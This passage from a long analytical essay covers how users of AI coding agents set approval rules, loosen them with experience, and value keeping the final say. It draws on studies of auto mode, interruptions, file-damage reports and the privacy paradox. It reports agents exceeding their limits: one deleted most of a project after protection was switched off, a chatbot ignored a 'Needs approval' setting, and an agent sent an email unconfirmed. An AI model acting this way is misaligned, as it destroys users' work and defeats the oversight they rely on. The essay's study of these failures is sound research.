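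It has published data on how people behaved under the old default. By June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a permission request. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Changing a default is better evidence of preference than keeping one, because it takes a deliberate step. These users wanted fewer interruptions, at least for some commands. It is less clear whether they wanted a model to review the commands instead, since many had settled for no review at all.

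## How permission settings change with experience

New users are usually more cautious than experienced ones, and some later loosen their agent's settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people setting rules for the first time mostly chose "ask".

### The first hour with an agent

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, send messages and run commands on the user's own machine. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales:

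| Task | How well it did | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked permission first. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited. Eight students were surprised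 that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

The email also got the lowest score for quality, so some of the regret may have been disappointment with the result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and only the email reached anyone else. A version of OpenClaw that showed users a draft before sending it might have caused no regret.

On the other four tasks, the students only moderately wanted to be asked, even in their first hour. Some of the later loosening may therefore be people adjusting their settings to what they wanted from the start. Nobody followed these students afterwards, so it is unclear whether the regret fades with practice.

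### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, when the default was still to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

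Anthropic's explanation for both figures is that people move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The figures would contradict each other if both measured caution. Suppose an agent is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves each action refuses the request, while a user who has turned requests off sees the edit on the screen and stops the agent. Both users object to the same edit, but only the second interrupts the agent.

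The switch to working without approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate with approval off and another with it on, and only the share of sessions without approval changes, from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in sessions without approval and 1% in the rest. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that open-source developers who had agreed to share their sessions interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, far below 21%, whether the agent wrote none of the final code or nearly all of it.

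Longer turns could account for much of the rest, because each extra action gives the user another chance to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per action stays the same, 84% more actions per turn would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Knowing the task is different from having used the tool for months, but a gap of that size between new and experienced users would be more than enough to explain the increase. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that they watch each action more closely.

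Watching also catches different problems. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users had most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user who is watching can stop an agent from working for 20 minutes on the wrong problem. But a command can delete a folder before the user can react, or while the user is away.

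Users make many of their corrections after the agent has finished. In a study by Baumann and colleagues, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months, while the rate at which developers interrupted the agent stayed stable.

### Settings that accumulate

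By June 2026, many Claude Code users had written very broad allow rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as any command that starts Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all active terminal users or only of the 49.5% with a rule. The share of all active terminal users who had given the agent nearly unrestricted permission through a rule is about 48% in the first case and 24% in the second.

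The proportion of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This does not necessarily mean that people were becoming more permissive, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it. If attitudes stayed the same and every user had a constant 5% chance of writing a first rule each week, about half would have one after 13 weeks. The proportion who had ever clicked "don't ask again" or used bypass mode, which skips permission checks, was 62%, and it too can rise without any change in attitudes. The 25% of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode are better evidence of current habits, because that figure counts sessions rather than everyone who has ever used a setting.

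Users may also write a broad rule because it takes less effort than a narrow one. A developer who only wants to stop approving the same few test scripts can allow everything in Python with one line, while a narrower rule means working out which scripts to list. Auto mode now ignores rules this broad so that they can't let commands skip its reviewing model, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

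### What users say about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. The questions about permission requests went to the 107 who had noticed such requests or weren't sure:

| Statement | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
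| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Steps back once the agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |

The interviewees gave different reasons for reading less. One had worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests were all similar. Others relied on a sandbox to contain mistakes, or had come to trust a particular agent. One had instead become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

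These answers probably overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading requests carefully. The researchers think the survey likely underestimates the share who have become less careful. The survey also questioned people only once, relying on their memory of any changes, and only 5.2% of respondents had used AI assistants for less than six months.

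*From Delegation to Action Approval* offers little sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it by watching more or taking other precautions. It compared how much freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more freedom approved actions without close review more often. In another 110 comparisons, more freedom was never significantly linked to greater or lesser use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach.

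Still, 57% of these developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The survey doesn't show whether these are the same people who approve without looking, and the researchers leave that as a hypothesis to test. If they are, some of the review skipped at approval happens later; otherwise, the people who give agents the most freedom may be the least likely to catch a mistake at any stage.

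### Trust, fatigue or selection

Experienced users may turn off approval because they have come to trust the agent or because they are tired of being asked. Another possibility is that few individuals change their settings. If people who dislike the agent leave and those who were always happy to let it run stay, selection will make experienced users look more permissive.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that users give agents more freedom as the agents earn their trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent that makes fewer mistakes deserves more freedom, but it also needs less correction, so interventions could have fallen even if users trusted it no more than before.

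Among Claude Code users generally, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Users gradually coming to trust the agent would produce this pattern, but so would a steady move to bigger tasks.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If trust depended mainly on evidence about reliability, people who knew of failures should be more careful, so this result counts against the trust explanation. It does so only mildly, because people who give agents riskier work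 may both see more incidents and face more requests.

**Fatigue** would explain why some practitioners said they had grown less careful, and why attention falls within a single session. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. The rise in interruptions is compatible with fatigue because most interruptions are about whether the agent is building the right thing, and users who are tired of approving commands can still care a great deal about that.

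Selection could produce the whole rise in auto-approval. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always use auto-approval, the other 80 never do, and nobody ever switches. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second reach 750 sessions, 8 people from the first group and 12 from the second remain, so the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%.

A gap that large is plausible because hardly any ordinary users could have reached 750 sessions. The study covered people who joined after 19 September and appeared on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who don't stop to approve each action can get through more sessions, and may run several at once.

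Selection would be stronger if some people consistently gave agents more freedom than others, and the developer survey suggests that they do. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom agents got, compared with 2.1% for the kind of work. The survey covered only current users, so it can't show whether cautious people had already left.

In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, when a session ran into trouble, novices at the task abandoned it without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may keep using the product, and the sample averaged fewer than two sessions per person. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often, and attributed this to habits they had developed.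 But people who succeed early may be more likely to keep using Claude, which could explain some of the difference.

Anthropic could test for selection by looking at the first 50 sessions of everyone who later reached 750, which is data it probably already has. If those users turned off approval in about 40% of these early sessions, selection explains the trend, but if they did so in only 20%, they became more willing to turn it off as they gained experience.

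Separating trust from fatigue is harder, because every extra session brings both more successes and more requests. The two explanations do lead to different expectations about what the same person will do:

| Event | If trust explains the change | If fatigue explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a costly mistake | The user tightens the settings | Little changes after the first shock |
| The user switches to an unfamiliar model | The user approves more by hand for a while | Little changes |
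| The user returns after two weeks away | Little changes | The user reads requests more closely at first |
| Two users see equal success, but one gets twice as many requests | Both loosen at about the same pace | The one with more requests loosens sooner |

The last comparison would work best as an experiment. A company could randomly assign new users to receive approval requests one at a time or in groups, with the same agent doing the same work, and record when each person turns approval off. It could also occasionally include a harmless request that looks dangerous, to see who is still reading the requests.

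### Why damage reports cannot give a rate of harm

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 file-misuse reports from February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of them (28%), users had let the agent act without asking.

That 28% is not directly comparable with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode, so the similar figures don't show that turning off the checks makes almost no difference. The collection covers 13 products over two years, while the 25% describes one product in June 2026. Also, only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. The other 132 describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness in a product.

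Even if the two figures were otherwise comparable, the comparison would depend on how likely each group is to report damage, which nobody knows. At face value, there were 1.14 times as many reports per session with the checks off as with them on. If people who had turned off the checks were half as likely to post about damage as those who had left them on, perhaps out of embarrassment, the true ratio of damaging incidents per session would be about 2.3. If they were twice as likely, because the damage was more dramatic, it would be about 0.6.

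Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where programmers file complaints about software, so damage to non-programmers' files is probably under-represented. Some damage also goes unnoticed. Among the reports that recorded whether the user knew about the harm, 10% involved a user who found out later and 8% a user who hadn't found out. Security researchers reported the cases in that 8%, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys.

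The reports are more useful for showing how damage happens and how bad it can be. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. One person using the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection was still off during the next job, when the agent deleted 90% of the project.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need a random sample of sessions, including uneventful ones, with the permission mode and kind of work recorded for each. They would also have to check the files afterwards, because neither the user nor the agent can be relied on to notice what is missing.

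## Why people want to keep the final say

Some people who use agents regularly, including about a fifth of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, still prefer to be asked about each action.

They could have two kinds of reason. One is instrumental: the user may know something the agent doesn't, such as which hotel is too far from the conference, and so reach a better outcome. The other is intrinsic, meaning that the user values making the decision whatever comes of it. The earlier break-even condition for asking counts only outcomes and the cost of answering. If being asked is worth *v* to the user in itself, asking beats an allow rule when

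h·d·L + v > c + (1−h)·f·B

The other symbols mean what they did before. If *v* is larger than *c*, the burden of answering, even a user who approves everything is better off being asked.

Everyday behaviour rarely shows why someone wants the final say. A person who approves every payment by hand may like being in charge, distrust the agent, or overrate their own judgement. To measure *v*, the value people place on deciding for its own sake, an experimenter has to hold their beliefs about the outcome fixed and see whether they still pay to decide.

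### What a decision right is worth

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran a two-part experiment. In the first part, one participant owned a decision and could keep it or hand it to a partner. The person who made the decision chose a project and how much effort to put into it. Greater effort cost more but made success more likely. Each person earned more from a different project, so a partner who took over would tend to pick the one that paid the owner less.

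The owner chose how much effort to make if they kept the decision. They also stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make for them to hand it over. The partner chose an effort level without seeing this minimum, so the owner had no reason to exaggerate it.

At that minimum, the owner should find keeping the decision and giving it away equally attractive. Each option is also a gamble with known odds and prizes. In the second part, the owners saw the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or give away, and stated the smallest certain sum they would accept in place of each. An owner who cared only about money in the first part should state the same sum for both.

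In an invented example, an owner who keeps the decision has a 50% chance of winning $20. If they hand it over, their partner will choose a favourite project that pays the owner $16 if it succeeds. An owner who cares only about average winnings should hand over the decision once the partner's effort gives the project a 62.5% chance of success, because both options are then worth an average of $10. If the owner instead insists on a 75% chance, they are holding out for an average of $12, which means they value keeping the decision itself at $2.

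In the experiment, owners valued the lottery they got by handing over the decision about 17% more, on average, than the one they got by keeping it. A large majority put some intrinsic value on deciding. Dislike of risk can't easily explain the gap, because it affects the same gambles in both parts of the experiment. The intrinsic value of deciding was higher when more money was at stake.

Why people value the right to decide is less settled. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis, found that people who valued it for its own sake tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination. When they stood to lose money, they also tended to dislike interference from others. Aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive.

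### Paying to rely on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, tested whether people would give up money to have their earnings depend on themselves. According to their 2012 working paper of the same title, participants previewed 20 logic questions, ten from a quiz they would take later and ten from a partner's quiz. They estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question and were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. They learned about the next stage, a series of choices between two bets, only after giving these estimates. One bet paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly.

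People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would bet on themselves half the time, because the computer drew the questions at random. The participants were overconfident, so by their own estimates they should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8–15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

The working paper reports a smaller gap, 59.9% against 56.3%, for the three groups who had their own estimates on the screen when they chose. Members of a fourth group, who saw the questions but never gave estimates, bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices. People may choose control more often when nothing reminds them of what they give up for it.

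They were also less likely to back themselves when that meant taking a much worse bet. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants backed themselves in 65.8% of choices, compared with the 53.8% their estimates implied. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, participants almost always took the better bet.

People varied widely around the average. Sixty-nine participants chose as if they had a consistent price for control. On the stricter of two estimates, 45 of them put no value on control, 18 would pay for it, and six would pay to avoid it. The 18 gave up about $3 of expected winnings on a $20 bet. A product that asks everyone about everything would serve that minority to the detriment of the rest.

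Some of this premium could come from a dislike of vague odds, since people know less about a partner's abilities than about their own. Owens and colleagues gave some groups more information about the partner, and the average individual premium did not fall. But when they pooled all the choices, the effect nearly vanished in the best-informed group. They attribute this to a few participants who repeatedly bet on the partner against their own estimates. That explanation is plausible, but the question remains partly open.

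Both experiments gave participants more to do than a permission request does. Participants in *The Control Premium* kept control by doing the task themselves, and those in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* chose the project and supplied the effort. A user asked to approve a flight booking hasn't searched for flights or compared them, and can only approve or refuse. People may value that veto less than the control participants had in the experiments.

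The results suggest that people's desire to decide for themselves is a better reason to ask them about purchases than about frequent, low-stakes commands. If a user values the final say at 10% of what is at stake, *v* is $3.50 for a $35 airport ride, far more than the 10 cents it might cost to answer. For a shell command that saves 20 cents' worth of time, *v* is 2 cents.

### An adviser or a delegate

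People also like to have some control over decisions that software makes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts of students' test scores. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which was imperfect but more accurate than they were. In one experiment, about 47% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70% when they could adjust each forecast slightly. Allowing adjustments of up to ten percentile points instead of two made little difference.

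A two-point adjustment can't fix a bad forecast, so the hope of a better result is a poor explanation for why people want the adjustment. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be partly the author of the result, and cites the two control experiments above as further examples.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people would give a language model. They recruited 243 people online to trade coloured chips in 81 groups of three. Each chip had a different private value to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same model. An *adviser* suggested a move that the player could accept or change. A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player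 couldn't veto it. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

Afterwards, the players said which kind of help they would want in a future game:

| Kind of help | Wanted it next time | Offers made with the AI's help | Group's gains compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | 43.4% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 48.5% | +8.4 points |
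| None | 21.4% | – | – |

The last column shows the change in gains as a percentage of the most the group could have earned. Groups without AI reached 53.7%.

The delegate produced the largest gains, but the evidence that it helped at all is weak. The 8.4-point improvement was no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned to play with or without it.

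Most of the difference in value between adviser and delegate games came from offers that players wrote without help, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Players in delegate games may have followed the delegate's example, or better negotiators may have chosen to write their own offers in those games. Zhu and colleagues think the adviser did worse because people weakened its suggestions. Players did change 29% of the offers it recommended, more often making them smaller than larger, but the AI-assisted offers that other players accepted created almost as much value in adviser games as in delegate games (3.20 against 3.29).

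It is also unclear whether the players who wanted an adviser were giving up money to keep control. They were deliberately not told that the model traded better than people do. Someone who doesn't know how good an assistant is has good reason to check its work just to get better results, and many who chose the adviser said it was effective. Others did mention control, including one who liked the adviser because "I still have full control". In any case, the amount they gave up was small. If the estimate is right, access to a delegate raised an individual's gains by about 16%, or roughly 70 cents on the average bonus of $4.50.

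More than twice as many players said they wanted the adviser as said they wanted the delegate, but they used the delegate for nearly as many offers as the adviser. They may have found it easier to give up control for one turn because they could take it back on the next.

### What people say they want to keep

The chip game had one kind of task, but Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with distress. Each person rated one task from each area, saying how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose all of it in 15% of the answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest.

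People were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. The participants were probably more open to delegation than most people, because all of them had used AI and 62% had a positive attitude towards it.

The survey allows a rough comparison of the two reasons for holding back. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rise of about half a point in desired automation. Each extra point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling was associated with a drop of less than a tenth of a point. Most of the reluctance therefore looks instrumental, though fulfilment only partly measures intrinsic value, since a person may get no joy from paying bills and still want to decide which ones to pay.

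Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to arrange an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers call this *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps some involvement or authority. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. But the question didn't mention approval, and many people who would want it may not have thought to say so, so the 8.8% is best read as the share who think of keeping the final say without being prompted.

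When the task is to pass on private information, people's objections depend on the content of the message. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 US adults situations from a set of 60, such as someone telling a mutual friend about another person's recent trauma. For each situation, participants accepted or rejected each of nine versions of the message, which ranged from general to very detailed and from anonymous to naming the person. Some read that the sender would share the message personally, and others that the sender's AI agent would share it automatically.

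Delegating to an AI had no significant overall effect on what people accepted. When senders shared information about themselves, acceptance was lower with an AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Delegation did have a clear effect on people in the role of recipient, who became less willing to accept messages that fully identified someone. Their acceptance fell by 28–30 percentage points when the sender was sharing their own information, and by 13–15 points when it was somebody else's. When the information was about somebody else, delegation also made recipients more willing to accept a detailed message that named nobody.

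People seem to worry specifically about an agent handling names, since a general wish to keep decisions away from AI would have lowered acceptance of all nine versions. Requiring the agent to ask before it sends a message that identifies someone would fit that worry better than requiring it to ask before every message. But Guo and colleagues didn't let participants approve messages first, so the experiment can't show whether being asked would have reassured them.

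### How control can lead to more risk

The reassurance of having control can lead people to take more risk, so a feature meant to protect them can leave them more exposed. This is the *control paradox*. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked people sensitive questions and gave some of them explicit control over which answers would be published. Those people disclosed more sensitive information, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*.

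Participants decided what to publish, but they couldn't control who would read their answers or what readers would do with them, and much of the danger comes from those later steps. Their control over publishing seems to have reassured them about what came after.

Permission requests could have the same effect. A user might connect a bank account to an agent only because it promises to ask before each payment. Suppose the user would otherwise have let the agent take *N* risky actions, and the promise raises this to *N′*. The expected harm rises if

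N′/N > 1/(1−d)

If the user's detection rate, *d*, is 60%, they can give the agent up to 2.5 times as much risky work before the total harm increases. If *d* is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the limit is 1.16 times as much. The extra work also has benefits, so the user may not be worse off even if total harm increases. But a user who overestimates *d* will give the agent too much risky work.

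Helping to build an agent may also make people trust it too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents that would represent their preferences about household energy. At first, all 12 wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with their explicit permission. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers to three test questions with their own, and refined the description if the answers differed too much. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

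People and their agents separately answered a new set of questions, and agreement between each agent and its owner ranged from almost none to complete. The agents resembled one another more than the people did, and none of them chose "neither", though some of the people did. One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the owner was against.

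Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen the agent do well after corrections and had not seen how it did on the new questions. Some also came to prefer the agent's answer to their own, so part of the agreement came from people shifting towards the agent's answers.

Fell's study is weaker evidence than the research on the control paradox. Brandimarte and colleagues compared people with more and less control, but Fell had no group who received a ready-made agent, so the 12 participants might have trusted one just as much. Opinions about unfamiliar energy policies can also change from one week to the next, which would make even a good agent look wrong. But both studies suggest that people who control one part of a process, such as publication or the agent's description, may mistakenly become confident about parts they don't control.

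### When a request gives only the feeling of control

In Yan's experiment, people felt equally in control whether an arrangement blocked 60% or 40% of overreach. Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people make tiny adjustments gained their acceptance almost as well as letting them make larger ones. A company could therefore make users comfortable with an agent by sending approval requests that do little to protect them.

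One argument is that a right people value benefits them even if they use it badly. Participants in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* could see the odds and prizes and still gave up money to decide for themselves. If someone knowingly pays for the final say, counting only the outcomes leaves out something they valued enough to pay for. Owens and colleagues argue that losing money through a mistaken belief plainly makes a person worse off, but that it isn't clear whether giving up money for control does.

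The reply holds only if users actually have the final say they value. In Michael and Roesner's test, the Claude chatbot ignored a "Needs approval" setting. A user in that position may feel in control but has no veto. The problem is milder when a request shows an unreadable command, because the user can still refuse but has little basis for doing so.

It also assumes that users know what the right costs them. In the earlier invented example, where one action in 1,000 does $2,000 of damage, a user who refuses 13.6% of harmful actions saves 27 cents per action, before the 10-cent cost of answering. A reviewing model that blocks 89% of them, like Anthropic's, would save $1.78. Leaving aside harmless actions that either might refuse, keeping the decision costs the user $1.61 per action, including the time to answer. A user who wrongly believes they catch 90% would put that cost at 8 cents, and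 might keep the final say for that reason but give it up if they knew the actual cost.

Keeping the final say can also harm other people. An employee's enjoyment of approving each command doesn't make up for the harm to customers when a careless approval deletes their records. But the employee may have to answer for the agent's mistakes, which is an instrumental reason to want the final say even if a model would make fewer mistakes.

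An experiment could test whether users want the final say for its own sake or because they hope it will protect them. Researchers could measure how many dangerous requests each user catches, show users their own results and the model's, and then ask who should decide. Users who still wanted the final say would value deciding for itself, while those who gave it up would have wanted it for protection, though reviewing requests had given them little.

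## Where stated preferences and choices part

Someone can insist on having the final say over an agent and then approve nearly everything it proposes. Whether that is inconsistent depends on what the person said beforehand. We can infer different things about later choices from a general attitude, a survey answer, a standing rule and a written instruction.

Suppose an agent asks to read a user's private messages to find the restaurant where a friend has booked a table. The user allows it, although something they said earlier seems to point the other way:

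| What the user said earlier | Allowing it is reasonable if | Allowing it is inconsistent if |
|---|---|---|
| A general attitude: "I care about the privacy of my messages" | The search is narrow and the user expects the agent to pass nothing on | The user sees this very search as a violation but allows it anyway |
| A hypothetical choice: "I would refuse such a request" | The real request explains its purpose, which the survey left out | The survey described the same request, and the user only imagined being more careful |
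| A rule set in advance: "ask me", chosen with the intention of refusing | The user has since learned that the agent deletes what it reads | The user has learned nothing new and is simply tired of requests |
| A written instruction: "Read only messages about travel" | The user forgot about restaurants and would gladly add them | The user rereads the instruction, stands by it and keeps allowing other searches |

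A rule determines what happens to an action, while an instruction describes the user's wishes so that the agent can apply them to new cases. Users can describe those wishes badly even when their preferences are stable.

To show that someone's stated preference and choice are inconsistent, a researcher has to establish that both concerned the same messages, reader and purpose, and that the person learned nothing relevant in between. Most well-known studies do not establish all of this.

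### The privacy paradox

The *privacy paradox* is the gap between people's concern for privacy and their readiness to give data away. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) traces the name to a 2007 article by Norberg, Horne and Horne, who found that people disclosed more information than they had said they would.

Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, had already found a similar gap. They invited 206 people in Berlin, nearly all students, to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket with a chance of a 60% discount, and analysed the behaviour of 171. Before shopping, everyone answered questions about privacy and signed a statement that their data would go to an unnamed organisation. One version listed their rights under European law, and the other included a warning that nobody knew what the recipient would do with the data.

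A sales bot called Luci then let shoppers enter their home address, without explaining why it was needed, and asked them 56 questions, any of which they could decline. Some were about the product, but others asked how photogenic or conceited the shoppers thought they were. The people with the strongest privacy concerns still answered 86% of the questions, only ten percentage points fewer than the least concerned. Which statement they had signed made no significant difference.

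In an earlier test, other people judged about a third of the questions inappropriate. Shoppers skipped only about 14% of all questions, so on average they must have answered more than half of the inappropriate ones.

The home addresses tell a different story:

| Attitude before shopping | People | Gave their home address |
|---|---|---|
| Little concern | 42 | 64% |
| Mainly worried about profiling of their interests and habits | 45 | 36% |
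| Mainly worried about revealing their identity | 34 | 24% |
| Worried about both | 50 | 26% |

Attitudes predicted who gave an address, though about a quarter of the most worried people gave one for no reason. They were much worse at predicting who answered the bot's questions, perhaps because answering helped it recommend a product. Some answers may also have been false. The researchers asked shoppers to skip a question rather than lie, but a log of clicks can't show whether they complied.

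Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, report an experiment they first described in 2017. It was part of the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Changing the order of the featured wallets also affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data, while more information about the tradeoffs didn't bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

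Solove describes a survey about Gmail that comes closest to the example of the agent and the messages. Respondents rated automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay for a service that didn't scan, and the median amount among those was $15 a year. These answers are compatible, because a person can strongly dislike scanning and still think that a company should stop it without charging, or doubt that paying would make much difference.

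### Do specific choices contradict general attitudes?

Solove argues that the paradox doesn't exist, because the attitudes and the behaviour concern different things. Applied to the private messages, the argument runs as follows:

1. **A choice is a decision about risk in one setting.** Allowing the search shows that the user thought the risk of this search, by this agent, was low enough to accept for the sake of convenience.
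2. **An attitude concerns how much privacy matters in general.** It can include other people's privacy and the right to choose for oneself. A person can value the right to vote and still stay at home on election day.
3. **A choice in one setting says little about others.** The same user might refuse if their employer's agent wanted to run the search, or if the agent wanted their medical records.
4. **Sharing information doesn't give up all privacy in it.** The user may still expect the agent to keep the messages secure and not use them for advertising.

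If all four are right, nobody can infer from the search that the user cares little about privacy. Solove gives the example of a shopper who tells an online bookshop the name of a favourite book for a $1 discount. The shopper has judged that $1 is worth the risk of telling that shop. If the book attacked the shopper's employer and the boss wanted to know about it, the shopper would probably want much more money to name it to the boss.

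This is a good reply to people who argue for weaker privacy laws on the grounds that users disclose personal data in return for small savings. A German experiment that Solove discusses shows why. Nearly all participants bought a DVD from a shop that charged one euro less but asked for their income and date of birth, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their data. They may have thought that a shop bound by European privacy law would do little harm with their income.

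But Solove's argument explains a gap between a vague attitude and an act better than a gap between two answers about similar acts. Norberg and colleagues asked about intentions to disclose, and some of the Berlin shoppers who had worried specifically about revealing their identity gave their home address minutes later. In Yan's experiment, people who had first answered "never" and then set an ask rule still approved 24 of 56 matching actions.

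If a user can say "I care about privacy" and still make almost any choice, an agent can't tell from that statement whether to open the user's messages.

The philosopher Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which Solove cites, offers a more precise test. Sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without agreeing that the doctor may tell the patient's employer.

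The question "May the agent read your messages?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the purpose or who will eventually receive the information. An agent might read messages to look up a restaurant or to build an advertising profile, and a user can consistently allow the first and forbid the second. If the user's answer changes even when the sender, recipient, subject, content and terms stay the same, inconsistency becomes a better explanation.

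The theory concerns shared norms, so it can't fully determine what one user wants. The friend who wrote the messages also has expectations, and the user's permission may not satisfy them. And people have had little time to develop norms about agents reading messages.

### Keeping a decision open

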